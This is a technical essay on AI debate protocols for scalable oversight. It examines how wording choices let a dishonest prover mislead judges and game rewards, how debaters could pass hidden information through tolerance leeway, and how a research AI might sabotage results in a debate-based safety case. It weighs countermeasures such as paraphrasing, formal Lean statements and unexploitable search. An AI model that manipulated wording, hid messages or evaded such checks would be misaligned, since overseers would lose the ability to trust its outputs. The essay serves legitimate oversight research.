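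If rewording only made arguments less stable, honest provers would therefore lose their reward, but dishonest ones would not benefit. Barnes wrote in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary that she had always thought of obfuscated arguments as this kind of completeness problem. But rewording can also change the judge's answers at the leaves, and the soundness proof treats those answers as the truth.

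The rewards are small compared with the effect wording can have. An honest prover's reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/243, or about 0.0041, when ρ = 3 and there are d = 4 levels. The reward in the last round, where the judge answers the leaf, is on a scale of 1.

A small error rate in the judge lets the estimator take most of the honest prover's reward. If wording misleads 1% of judges about each true leaf, the estimator can give each of these leaves a probability of 0.99, which matches how often judges say yes, so the prover gains nothing in the last round. By linking the errors, the estimator can give the true claims one level up a probability of 0.97, then 0.91 and 0.73 at the next two levels, and 0.19 to the main claim. These probabilities are consistent with one another, so the prover has no error to point out. Its expected reward falls from 0.0041 to 0.0008. If wording misled one judge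 in 81, the estimator could give the true main claim a probability of 0, and the honest prover would earn nothing.

For false claims, the result depends on when the prover settles the wording. The estimator can allow for wording that it sees before it answers, or that it can predict from the prover's habits. If judges tend to accept a particular false leaf because of its phrasing, the estimator gives that leaf a high probability, and the prover gains nothing from the phrasing in the last round. But to stay consistent, the estimator then has to give the false claim above it a high probability too, and so on up to the main claim. The prover therefore gets the same 0.0041 as it would for a true claim, so it no longer does worse by lying.

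Wording is more dangerous when the prover chooses it after the estimator has answered. The formal protocol leaves little room for this: the prover supplies a leaf's text after the estimator gives its probability, but without seeing the rest of the debate, so an estimator that knows the prover's habits can predict the text. But debaters using ordinary language might rephrase a leaf at the last moment. If the prover has said "too low" and its new wording raises the share of judges who say yes by two percentage points, it gains 0.02, nearly five times the reward for honesty. It could also say "too high" and then make the leaf hard to understand.

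An honest prover can use these tricks too, so lying earns more only if the gain from rewording is more than 0.0041 larger for false claims than for true ones. If a prover gains 0.020 from rewording a true claim and 0.022 from rewording a false one, honesty is still better by about 0.002. If the gain for the false claim is 0.025, lying is better by about 0.001. Differences of this size are plausible, since cautious rewriting often helped false claims more than true ones in Wu and colleagues' tests. Even when honesty earns more, the prover learns from its rewards to manipulate wording.

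Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculate how often a trained prover answers correctly. To guarantee 95% correct answers in this example, training must bring each debater within about 0.00004 of its best available payoff. If an average advantage of 0.002 for false claims is added to their calculation, the permitted share of wrong answers rises from 5% to almost 10%. With an advantage of 0.0041, the calculation no longer limits the share of wrong answers.

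They suggest that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from the prover's average payoff, because a dishonest prover should earn less than a known threshold. Gains from rewording would make this test unreliable. A prover that always lies, but gains 0.02 from a late rewording in one debate out of five, averages 0.004, which is almost exactly what an honest prover earns without tricks.

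### Many runs with a judge who makes mistakes

The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues assumes an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same string. An honest prover with a sufficiently stable argument then wins every run, so one loss is enough to identify a dishonest prover. In the four-level example with a ρ of 3, each run has a 1/81 chance of catching a false claim, so catching one with 99% probability takes 371 runs.

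This rule would be unworkable with real judges. If wording makes judges reject a true leaf 1% of the time, an honest prover passes all 371 runs only about 2% of the time.

The obvious repair is to count losses and reject the claim only when they pass a threshold. Let e be the highest probability that the judge answers any given leaf wrongly. An honest prover loses at most a fraction e of its runs. A lying prover must defend a false leaf in at least 1/81 of its runs, and the judge rejects that leaf with probability at least 1 − e, so the prover loses at least (1 − e)/81 of its runs. A threshold can separate the two only if e is below 1/82, or about 1.2%, and the number of runs needed rises steeply as e approaches that limit. The table shows how many runs it takes to judge each kind of prover correctly 99% of the time.

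| Leaf error | Honest prover loses at most | Lying prover loses at least | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.23% | 371 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.23% | 815 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.23% | 3,400 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.22% | 48,000 |

With a leaf error of 0.5%, the debates use about half as many judgments as reading all 6,561 leaves of the tree, and with an error of 1% they use seven times as many.

If different judges make different mistakes, asking several of them about each leaf requires far fewer judgments. When each judge is wrong 1% of the time, a majority of five independent judges is wrong about 0.001% of the time. An honest prover then has a 99.6% chance of surviving all 371 runs, which require 1,855 judgments in total.

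But an average error of 1% could also mean that judges read 99% of leaves correctly and nearly all of them misread the remaining 1%. A vote among judges doesn't help with those leaves, and neither does repeating the debate, because each run draws a new leaf but doesn't change how judges read it. A prover can also seek out such leaves. In the four-level tree, as few as 16 false leaves can support a false main claim, and if the prover finds a misleading wording for each of them, it never loses a run. If the judge misreads one wording in ten and the prover can try 50 wordings for each leaf, it has a 92% chance of finding misleading wordings for all 16. The threshold therefore works only if e is small for every leaf a prover might write, and a low average doesn't establish that.

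### A two-point shift in doubly-efficient debate

Suppose an honest debater in doubly-efficient debate correctly predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in a caffeine study, but the raters receive a slightly different wording, for which the share is 77%. This shift of two percentage points is 12 times the tolerance of 1/600 that applies when K is 1. With 20 million answers, the measured share will almost certainly be within 0.05 percentage points of 77%, so the honest debater loses. The opponent needs only one question with such a shift. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives an honest debater with a true claim at least a 60% chance of winning, but here the debater has practically no chance. Exact copying prevents this, as long as the raters see the same string the debater made its prediction about.

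The rules are much stricter here than the computation requires. When K is 1, moving every answer by two points changes the probability of a "yes" verdict by less than 0.02. That is small compared with the gap the protocol has to detect, between above 2/3 for true claims and below 1/3 for false ones. A designer could therefore widen the tolerance to 2.5 points and measure each share to within half a point, which takes about 92,000 answers instead of millions. A two-point rewording would then not make an honest debater lose. A dishonest debater could be wrong by at most five points on any question: 2.5 from the tolerance, two from rewording and half a point from measurement. When K is 1, that adds at most 0.05 to the probability of a "yes" verdict on a false claim. When K is 4, it could add 0.2, which is more than the distance from 1/3 to 1/2, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

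Wider tolerances also give debaters more room to pass hidden information to the judge. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study debaters who win with a correct answer but use the leeway in the rules to tell the judge something else, such as a hint about a hypothesis nobody asked about. In their model of doubly-efficient debate, small biases in the stated probabilities don't affect who wins, but they can convey information. The amount they can convey grows with the square of their size and can add up in proportion to the number of rounds. Widening the tolerance from 1/600 to 1/40 (2.5 percentage points) makes the permitted bias 15 times as large, so each round could carry up to 225 times as much hidden information.

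Holland and colleagues propose checking groups of consecutive rounds for a persistent bias, which narrows this leeway but takes more of the verifier's time. Their broader point also applies to wording. Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose which true claims to present, in what order and with what framing, and so can mislead a judge about other matters without making a false claim.

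### Would ample evidence be enough?

One reply to these problems is that people should settle fuzzy questions only with ample evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, consider it reasonable to distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise subclaims. The protocol is right to reject an argument that fails because a few judges misread a sentence.

This helps a lot when wording misleads judges only occasionally. If all nine studies at every level are favourable, ρ is 1.8 instead of 3. Over four levels, the reward for honesty rises from 0.0041 to 0.053, so lying would be the better strategy only if wording gave false claims an advantage of more than five points. The leaf error that eliminates an honest prover's reward rises from 1.2% to 9.5%. In the October protocol, about 46 runs are enough to catch a liar with 99% probability. Even without a threshold,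 an honest prover whose true leaves fail 1% of the time passes all 46 runs 63% of the time.

The reply is much less convincing when one phrase misleads judges about many subclaims at once. Stability does allow for linked errors, but only if each subclaim is rarely wrong. Suppose all nine subclaims begin "Study N was sound", and most judges take "sound" to mean only that a journal published the study. Judges will accept subclaims about badly flawed studies, as long as those studies reported a benefit. If all nine studies reported a benefit but only three were sound, the judges will still accept all nine subclaims. The false claim that most of the studies are sound and favourable will appear to have the best possible support, with a ρ of 1.8. So a limit on ρ doesn't reveal this bias, and the bias can even help a weak argument meet the limit.

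*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the forum version of the 2026 paper, warns that existing methods such as debate may fail because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. The demand for ample evidence makes that gap more important, because someone has to establish that nine yeses don't all come from the same misunderstanding.

### Irving's answer about biased judges

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, raised the problem of systematic bias. If people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable and claims with a positive tone as probable, the prover could exploit this, because it writes the subclaims and picks the one to pursue. The estimator could defend itself by predicting the judge's answers, but those answers may contradict one another. Steiner suspected the prover could then catch the estimator either for disagreeing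 with the judge or for being inconsistent.

The July 2026 rules are open to the same attack. The estimator has to give a claim a probability before it sees how the prover will split it. Suppose the prover knows two valid splits, one with positively worded leaves that make the claim come out true, and one with negatively worded leaves that make it come out false. The prover can then choose whichever split makes the estimator's probability more wrong, so the estimator's safest choice is 0.5. Even then, the prover gains about 0.006 in the four-level example, more than the reward for honesty, whether the claim is true or false. The soundness proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all valid splits of a claim agree on a single right answer.

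Irving replied that the safety of debate depends on whether the full computation, with every branch of the tree explored and judged, would give safe results even after small disturbances. It also depends on whether training on debates leads to one of those results. A systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe, and then it doesn't matter how well debate imitates it. Irving called this a big issue but said that protocols might still withstand some kinds of systematic error.

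He is right about where the problem lies, but his answer concedes Steiner's point. If judges misread a sentence, reading the entire tree doesn't correct them. A text distance wouldn't have either, since a judge can be wrong about two similar sentences in the same way. It would only have limited how much more a prover could gain by searching among similar wordings.

The post Irving referred to, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes one protocol of this kind. It assumes that judges are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but not which ones. The opponent may overwrite the judge's answers to up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win only with an argument that survives any such changes. In the four-level tree with a ρ of 3, the opponent can defeat a true claim by overwriting 16 of the 6,561 leaves,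 so ε, measured over those leaves, has to be below 0.24%.

The post then discusses which questions to use when measuring ε. Judges may be right about 99.9% of the questions people normally ask but wrong about most of the questions trained debaters put to them, because the debaters may steer towards an "alien distribution" where errors are common. The same could happen with wording if a prover learns to write sentences that few people would write.

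Measuring ε over ordinary questions also gives the opponent too much power. The questions that matter to one debate are a tiny share of all ordinary questions, so the opponent could overwrite every relevant answer without reaching the limit. A commenter made this objection with an example from computability theory. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. One suggestion in the discussion was to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams given more time. Another was to raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it slightly, but this would choose ε for usefulness rather than safety.

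### The judge in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. They argue that debate training can make the system good at debating, that a system good at debating is mostly honest, that it stays honest because training continues during use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

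Wording matters most for the second step, from good debating to honesty. Buhl and colleagues compare the system's answers with those of a hypothetical process that explores every argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges assess each path. Their argument requires this process to give true answers on most tasks, even after slight disturbances. One premise is stability, and they leave the evidence for it blank because they don't yet know how to support it.

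Sensitivity to wording mainly threatens the premise that the simulated judges' answers are accurate, rather than the stability premise. Accuracy requires that human judgment have little systematic error relative to reality, and that the simulation have little relative to human judgment. A rewording that moves people from a right answer to a wrong one threatens the first requirement, and one that moves the simulated judge but not people threatens the second. Buhl and colleagues note that failures of stability are less serious for safety.

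Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors, because random ones should "wash out" during training. A misleading phrase causes systematic errors, since it may mislead judges every time it appears, and training rewards the prover for using it again.

They propose trial debates as evidence about human judges, along with comparisons against known answers in subjects such as mathematics. They also point out that nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough. The calculations above suggest a limit for a given tree. With a ρ of 3 and four levels, the error has to be below about 1.2% at every leaf, and well below that for the October protocol to save any work. Trial debates would have to include wordings from a prover trained to win, since other wordings could make the judges look more reliable than they are.

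Buhl and colleagues also mention a wording problem that accurate judges can't fix. A debater might define a term such as "effective" differently in different subclaims, so that an invalid argument appears valid. Judges who each see only one leaf could answer every question correctly without noticing the switch. Buhl and colleagues say that cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater have to give consistent answers, avoids this problem but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

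Under the researchers' plan, each research paper from the system goes through n debates before anyone uses it, and is accepted only if it passes all of them. This test has the same weakness as the repeated runs in the October protocol. If each debate independently has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound paper, the paper survives 100 debates only 37% of the time. A paper containing a false sentence that consistently misleads judges, however, may pass all 100. The researchers acknowledge that true but subtly misleading claims might also get through.

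The rest of Buhl and colleagues' argument allows for some errors. They assume that every error is as harmful as possible and rely on the system being unable to make enough errors to succeed at sabotage. The argument could also allow for errors caused by wording if someone could limit how often they occur. Without a limit that covers the prover's own choice of words, the total error rate is unknown. Buhl and colleagues don't consider the argument strong with current techniques, and they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to achieve.

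Any measurement of the judges' errors would also go out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases, including earlier work by Buhl, for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries, which use safety cases to manage risks throughout a system's life. In this plan the debaters keep training while the system is in use, so their phrasing can keep changing, and developers would have to retest the judges on each new style of argument.

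## What can take the place of a text distance?

Without a text distance, nobody can calculate in advance how much a rewording will sway the judges. Developers can still measure the effect, change who chooses the words, or let the debaters argue about whether two wordings mean the same thing.

### Measuring every subclaim in both wordings

An experimenter can ask one group of judges about the main claim and all its subclaims in their original wording, and another group about the reworded versions. To get probabilities from models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sampling many answers or reading the probability the model assigns to each answer's token. They also suggest having both debaters' models go through an argument step by step, so an experimenter can compare their probabilities for each claim.

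These measurements can be used to test stability. Suppose the verdict on the main claim is wrong with probability 0.4 in the new wording, and ρ is 3. Stability limits the verdict's error to three times the largest subclaim error, so at least one subclaim must be wrong with probability 0.13 or more. If every measured subclaim error were smaller than that, the measurements would contradict stability.

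The test can fail only if judges give their own verdict on the main claim as well as their nine answers about the painkiller studies. A failure then means that they don't reach that verdict by counting favourable studies, perhaps because the new wording of the main claim misleads them. If the experimenter instead gets the verdict by applying the majority rule to each judge's nine answers, the test can't fail, because the ρ of a majority vote is a mathematical fact.

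A flipped verdict does not by itself contradict the theory. Suppose six of the nine studies are favourable, each of those six subclaims is wrong 16% of the time, and the errors come in pairs. The majority vote is then right 52% of the time. If a rewording raises each error rate to 17%, the vote is right only 49% of the time, so the more likely verdict changes from yes to no. No subclaim's probability has changed by more than one percentage point, and the vote is exactly as stable as the theory requires.

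The test also needs the true answers. If a meaning-preserving edit shifts the verdict's probability by 0.4, the verdict must be wrong with probability at least 0.4 in one of the two wordings. Some subclaim in that wording must have an error of at least 0.13. But when 95% of judges say yes to a subclaim, its error is 0.05 if it is true and 0.95 if it is false. Without knowing which is the case, the experimenter can't tell a contradiction from a confident mistake.

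Measuring each of these probabilities to within two percentage points takes around 20,000 answers for a single split into nine subclaims. A four-level tree contains 7,381 claims, and measuring all of them in both wordings would take almost 13 million answers. Direct measurement is therefore suited to auditing a sample of debates, and it covers only the wordings that the experimenter tried.

### Most edits instead of every edit

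A sample can support a weaker guarantee, such as "99% of edits drawn from this distribution shift J by at most 0.08". This would be useful if wordings arose by chance, but in a debate someone chooses them.

Suppose random rewordings of a subclaim shift J by normally distributed amounts with mean zero and standard deviation 0.03. More than 99% of these shifts are smaller than 0.08 in size, and the typical one is about 0.02. A prover that can predict the judges' reactions and picks the best of 100 wordings gains about 0.075 on average, which is 18 times the reward for honesty in a four-level debate with a ρ of 3. The prover would gain about 0.046 with ten wordings and about 0.116 with ten thousand.

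The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and that the prover predicts them perfectly. If the correlation between its predictions and the real shifts is 0.5, the gain from 100 wordings halves. But the bell curve may underestimate the gain. If 99% of rewordings have no effect and 1% raise J by 0.3, the standard deviation is still 0.03, but the best of 100 wordings raises J by 0.19 on average. The guarantee of 99% would still hold in this case.

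Choosing a distribution of test edits is also difficult. A developer might draw them from the ways people rephrase sentences, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI systems will make errors that don't resemble human mistakes. Irving's May 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, points out that developers always know the distribution of questions that trained debaters produce, because they can observe the debaters' behaviour. They can learn the distribution of wordings in the same way. If a trained prover's phrasing raised the average J of false leaves from 0.10 to 0.175, a test with about 330 judgments of its wordings and 330 of neutral ones would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

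In Irving's protocol, the opponent may overwrite a fraction ε of the judge's answers. It could use this right to counter misleading wordings, and nobody would have to measure how different two texts are. The opponent first has to commit to which answers it will overwrite, but a full list would be impossibly long. Irving therefore freezes a copy of the opponent, called Cliff, before the debate begins. The protocol can ask Cliff about any question, and resets it after each answer so that it can't adapt. The protocol also asks Cliff about randomly drawn questions, which need no human judges, to check that it doesn't overwrite too many answers. If Cliff overwrote none of the answers to about 1,250 random questions, this would establish with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.24%, the limit for the four-level tree.

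Cliff could, for example, reject every leaf that uses "sound" to mean only that a journal published the study. But this requires knowing before the debate which phrases mislead people. Irving suggests that it might be possible to build Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he doesn't know how. He is also unsure what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power.

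### Letting someone else choose the words

If the prover gains by choosing the wording, giving that choice to the opponent only reverses the advantage, because an opponent that picks the worst of 100 wordings for a true leaf lowers J by about 0.075. Each debater could instead supply one wording, with a coin flip deciding which one the judge sees. If both search equally well for favorable wordings, their effects cancel on average. They cancel less well when nearly all judges already agree. For example, if 97% of judges accept a true leaf, the prover can add at most three percentage points, but the opponent can still remove seven or more.

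A neutral model could instead rewrite every leaf in its own words. The prover would still influence the result, since it writes the original text. But if 100 versions from the prover lead to only five different rewrites, the prover is effectively choosing the best of five, and its gain falls from 0.075 to about 0.035. This works only if the neutral model doesn't share the prover's goals, which is hard to ensure if developers build both from the same base model.

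*Unexploitable Search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) studies a more general version of this problem. Many tasks have a large number of equally good answers, and an AI system could use its choice among them to leave hidden messages or to pursue a goal of its own over many tasks. Pfau and Irving want the system to choose at random among the good answers, and they explain why the obvious ways to force this fail. Rewarding varied output doesn't help much, since the system can vary the variable names in a program without making it any safer. Accepting only answers that a random mathematical function maps to zero works in theory, but finding such an answer takes far too long when there are many free choices.

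One proposal is a game between two systems, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly picks a category of outputs to treat as harmful, and Alice then produces an output. Bob wins only if Alice's output falls inside the category and he can produce a similar output outside it that scores about as well. Otherwise, Alice wins. Alice can't know Bob's category, so with unlimited computing power her best strategy is to choose uniformly at random from all the high-scoring outputs. If every harmful output is close to a harmless one of similar quality, this strategy makes at least half of her outputs harmless.

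In a debate, this game could discourage a prover from choosing synonyms to serve a hidden goal. It would do little against misleading wordings, because a wording that misleads the judge earns the prover a higher score, and Bob can't win by offering an honest wording that scores lower. Secret codes could also survive. To make the game practical, Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to categories that a short prompt can describe. They count it as an advantage that no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, but an arbitrary code made of synonyms would escape for the same reason.

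A commenter on the post doubted that the game could push the share of harmful outputs from half towards zero, and proposed penalizing a system for text that a person would be unlikely to write. The reply was that this would limit the system to human ability and require a steady supply of new human writing. Those drawbacks matter less if the penalty applies only to wording, because a debater can make a superhuman argument in ordinary sentences. Such a penalty would also keep the prover closer to wordings on which developers have tested the judges.

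### Averaging over paraphrases

A neutral party could also draw one paraphrase at random and show it to the judge. Let Q_t(s) be the probability that the paraphraser turns text t into text s. The probability of a yes is then an average,

J̄(t) = Σ Q_t(s) × J(s),

where the sum covers all possible paraphrases s. For two texts t and t′, the shift in this average obeys

|J̄(t) − J̄(t′)| ≤ ½ Σ |Q_t(s) − Q_t′(s)|.

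The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Since J lies between 0 and 1, moving a probability of 0.05 from some paraphrases to others can change the average by at most 0.05. The bound holds for any judge. If both texts lead to the same distribution of paraphrases, the shift is zero.

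The reasoning is the same as for randomized deletion, but the result can be much more useful. A good paraphraser gives a sentence and its negation entirely different paraphrases, so the distance is 1 and the judge can accept one and reject the other. Because each judge reads only one paraphrase, the method takes no more judgments than an ordinary debate.

The bound then depends on the paraphraser, whose small preferences for the wording it is given add up over a sentence. Suppose the paraphraser chooses between two equivalent expressions at each of ten places. Given the original subclaim, it picks each expression half the time. Given a reworded version, it picks the expression closer to the new wording 60% of the time. The total variation distance between the two distributions of paraphrases is then 0.26, about eight times the leaf error that a one-level debate can tolerate. The true shift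 may be far smaller, but this bound can't show that it is.

If the prover supplies the paraphrases, it can fill the set with misleading ones. An independent paraphraser may still change the meaning by mistake. For example, it might turn "reduced pain no more than a placebo did" into "reduced pain more than a placebo did" because most published trials report a benefit. If it did so every time, the true subclaim and its negation could get the same paraphrases. The bound would then correctly give a shift of zero, and the judges would accept a false claim.

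### Debating whether two wordings mean the same

The rules could treat "these two sentences are true in exactly the same cases" as another subclaim. An opponent who disagrees would describe a case in which only one of the sentences is true, such as a trial in which the average pain fell but fewer patients improved. The judge then answers a much narrower question than whether the two sentences are equivalent. A program that checks for entailment could help the opponent look for such cases.

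The extra subclaims make the argument more fragile. Suppose each of the nine study claims comes with a claim that its rewording is faithful, and a study counts towards the majority only if both are true. Suppose also that six studies are favourable and all the rewordings are faithful. Two of the six must still drop out to change the verdict, but each now drops out if either of its two claims is false. In the linear program of Li and colleagues, each of these 12 claims gets a weight of 1/2, so ρ doubles from 3 to 6. Over four levels, ρ^d rises from 81 to 1,296, and the number of runs needed to catch a lying prover with 95% probability rises from 242 to about 3,900.

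A designer can avoid most of this increase. If debaters copy each subclaim exactly until the last level and reword it only there, the figure is 3 × 3 × 3 × 6, or 162. If they need to reword at every level, judges can decide the faithfulness claims immediately instead of letting the debate split them further. Near the top of the tree, a false study claim is much harder to trace to a leaf than a false faithfulness claim is to check, so the protocol should select study claims more often. The best ratio of study claims to faithfulness claims is 66 to 1 at the top level and 1 to 1 at the last. With the best ratio at each level, the chance of catching a lying prover is 1 in 201 per run.

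| How debaters handle rewording over four levels | Chance of catching a false claim per run |
|---|---|
| Exact copying | 1 in 81 |
| Rewording at the last level only | 1 in 162 |
| Rewording at every level, with judges deciding faithfulness at once | 1 in 201 |
| Rewording at every level, with faithfulness claims split further | 1 in 1,296 |

These figures assume that judges can recognize a faithful rewording, but people often disagree about whether a rewording is faithful. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers compared mathematical statements with their translations into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Pairs of reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of cases. When two reviewers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so even the best pair had an average error rate of at least 4.5%. With a ρ of 6, a one-level debate can tolerate an error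 rate of only about 1.7% if the verdict is to be wrong less than 10% of the time. Comparing two English sentences may be easier than reading Lean, but it can also be harder, because English has no official definitions to settle a dispute.

A claim about wording also has its own wording, which could need another faithfulness claim. To avoid this, the rules can use one fixed sentence for all such claims and let only the two quoted texts vary.

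### Formal statements for mathematical subclaims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could require machine-checkable Lean proofs for all mathematical subclaims and keep debate for less precise ones. Lean's rules fix the meaning of a formal statement, so no judge would have to interpret it. A program would check the proofs, so it wouldn't matter that a long proof is unstable.

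Lean can also settle some questions about rewording. Zhang and colleagues took 183 pairs of formal translations, where both translations in a pair were of the same statement and had passed their test of faithfulness. They then searched for a proof that the two translations were equivalent, and found one for 113 pairs. The other 70 pairs may or may not be equivalent.

But Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses the claim the debaters were arguing about. A translation can compile, meaning that Lean accepts it as well-formed, and still leave out a condition or weaken the conclusion. *Lean-GAP* (2026) reports that an earlier project, FormalMATH, rejected 60.7% of well-formed statements because their meaning was wrong.

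Zhang and colleagues tested translations of 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A system built on GPT-5.2 that could revise its work using Lean's error messages produced 198 translations that compiled. Human reviewers found at least 54 of these, or 27%, unfaithful. One reviewer gave full marks to a false translation of the statement that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation is false because Lean's mathematical library assigns zero as the inverse of any matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the formal conditions but does not contain the identity.

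Newer models make far fewer of these errors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced more than 210 translations that compiled, without tools. A review of the translations that an automatic judge had rejected found one real error by GPT-6 Astra and three by Opus 5.5. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the true error rates may be higher. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Even so, the remaining errors may be rare enough for a one-level debate if nobody is searching for them.

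In a debate, a dishonest prover would look for unfaithful formal statements, especially ones weaker than intended, because these allow a valid proof of something other than the original claim. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of more than 7,500 Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind and outside contributors, gives an idea of how often unfaithful statements remain even when contributors are trying to get them right. An audit of 100 of its statements found 14 unfaithful ones. Three were weaker than intended, seven were slightly different problems at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove as written, which would hurt an honest prover.

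The project's methods for finding errors would also work for an opponent in a debate. Contributors prove simple facts about each new definition to check that it behaves as expected. Automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and a person inspects any success, because most successes expose a mistranslation. The project has corrected 291 mistranslations so far. An opponent could likewise show that a formal statement has an absurd consequence, or that a much simpler argument proves it.

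Translation software can also silently correct errors, which is dangerous when the subclaim is false. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean and checks them step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, that prevented the Lean statement from compiling. The system kept revising the statement until it compiled, which removed the student's mistake, even though it had been instructed to preserve the meaning of incorrect steps.

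In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) introduced such mistakes on purpose. In one of their examples, the step "2x = 14" becomes "2x = 16", and a faithful translation should keep the wrong number. When they changed a number in a proof from one set of competition problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in 96% of the translations they could classify. Two systems built to translate proofs did better, but still restored the original more than half the time. The instructions to produce Lean code that compiles may have encouraged the models to repair errors.

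Gui and colleagues also paraphrased entire problems without changing their meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated between 17.2% and 22.5% of the competition problems correctly, depending on the style of the text. A debate that relied on automatic translation would therefore still be sensitive to wording, but the sensitivity would be in the translator instead of the judge.

It would be safer to have the prover itself write the formal statement before the estimator gives a probability, and to treat that text as the subclaim from then on. The opponent could then challenge the translation once, where the argument changes from English to Lean. Everything below that point would be formal and would need no comparison, so a mathematical argument of any length would add only one faithfulness claim. Formal statements would help much less with the painkiller studies. Lean could check the arithmetic of a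 majority vote or a statistical test, but a person would still have to decide whether study 4 was sound.
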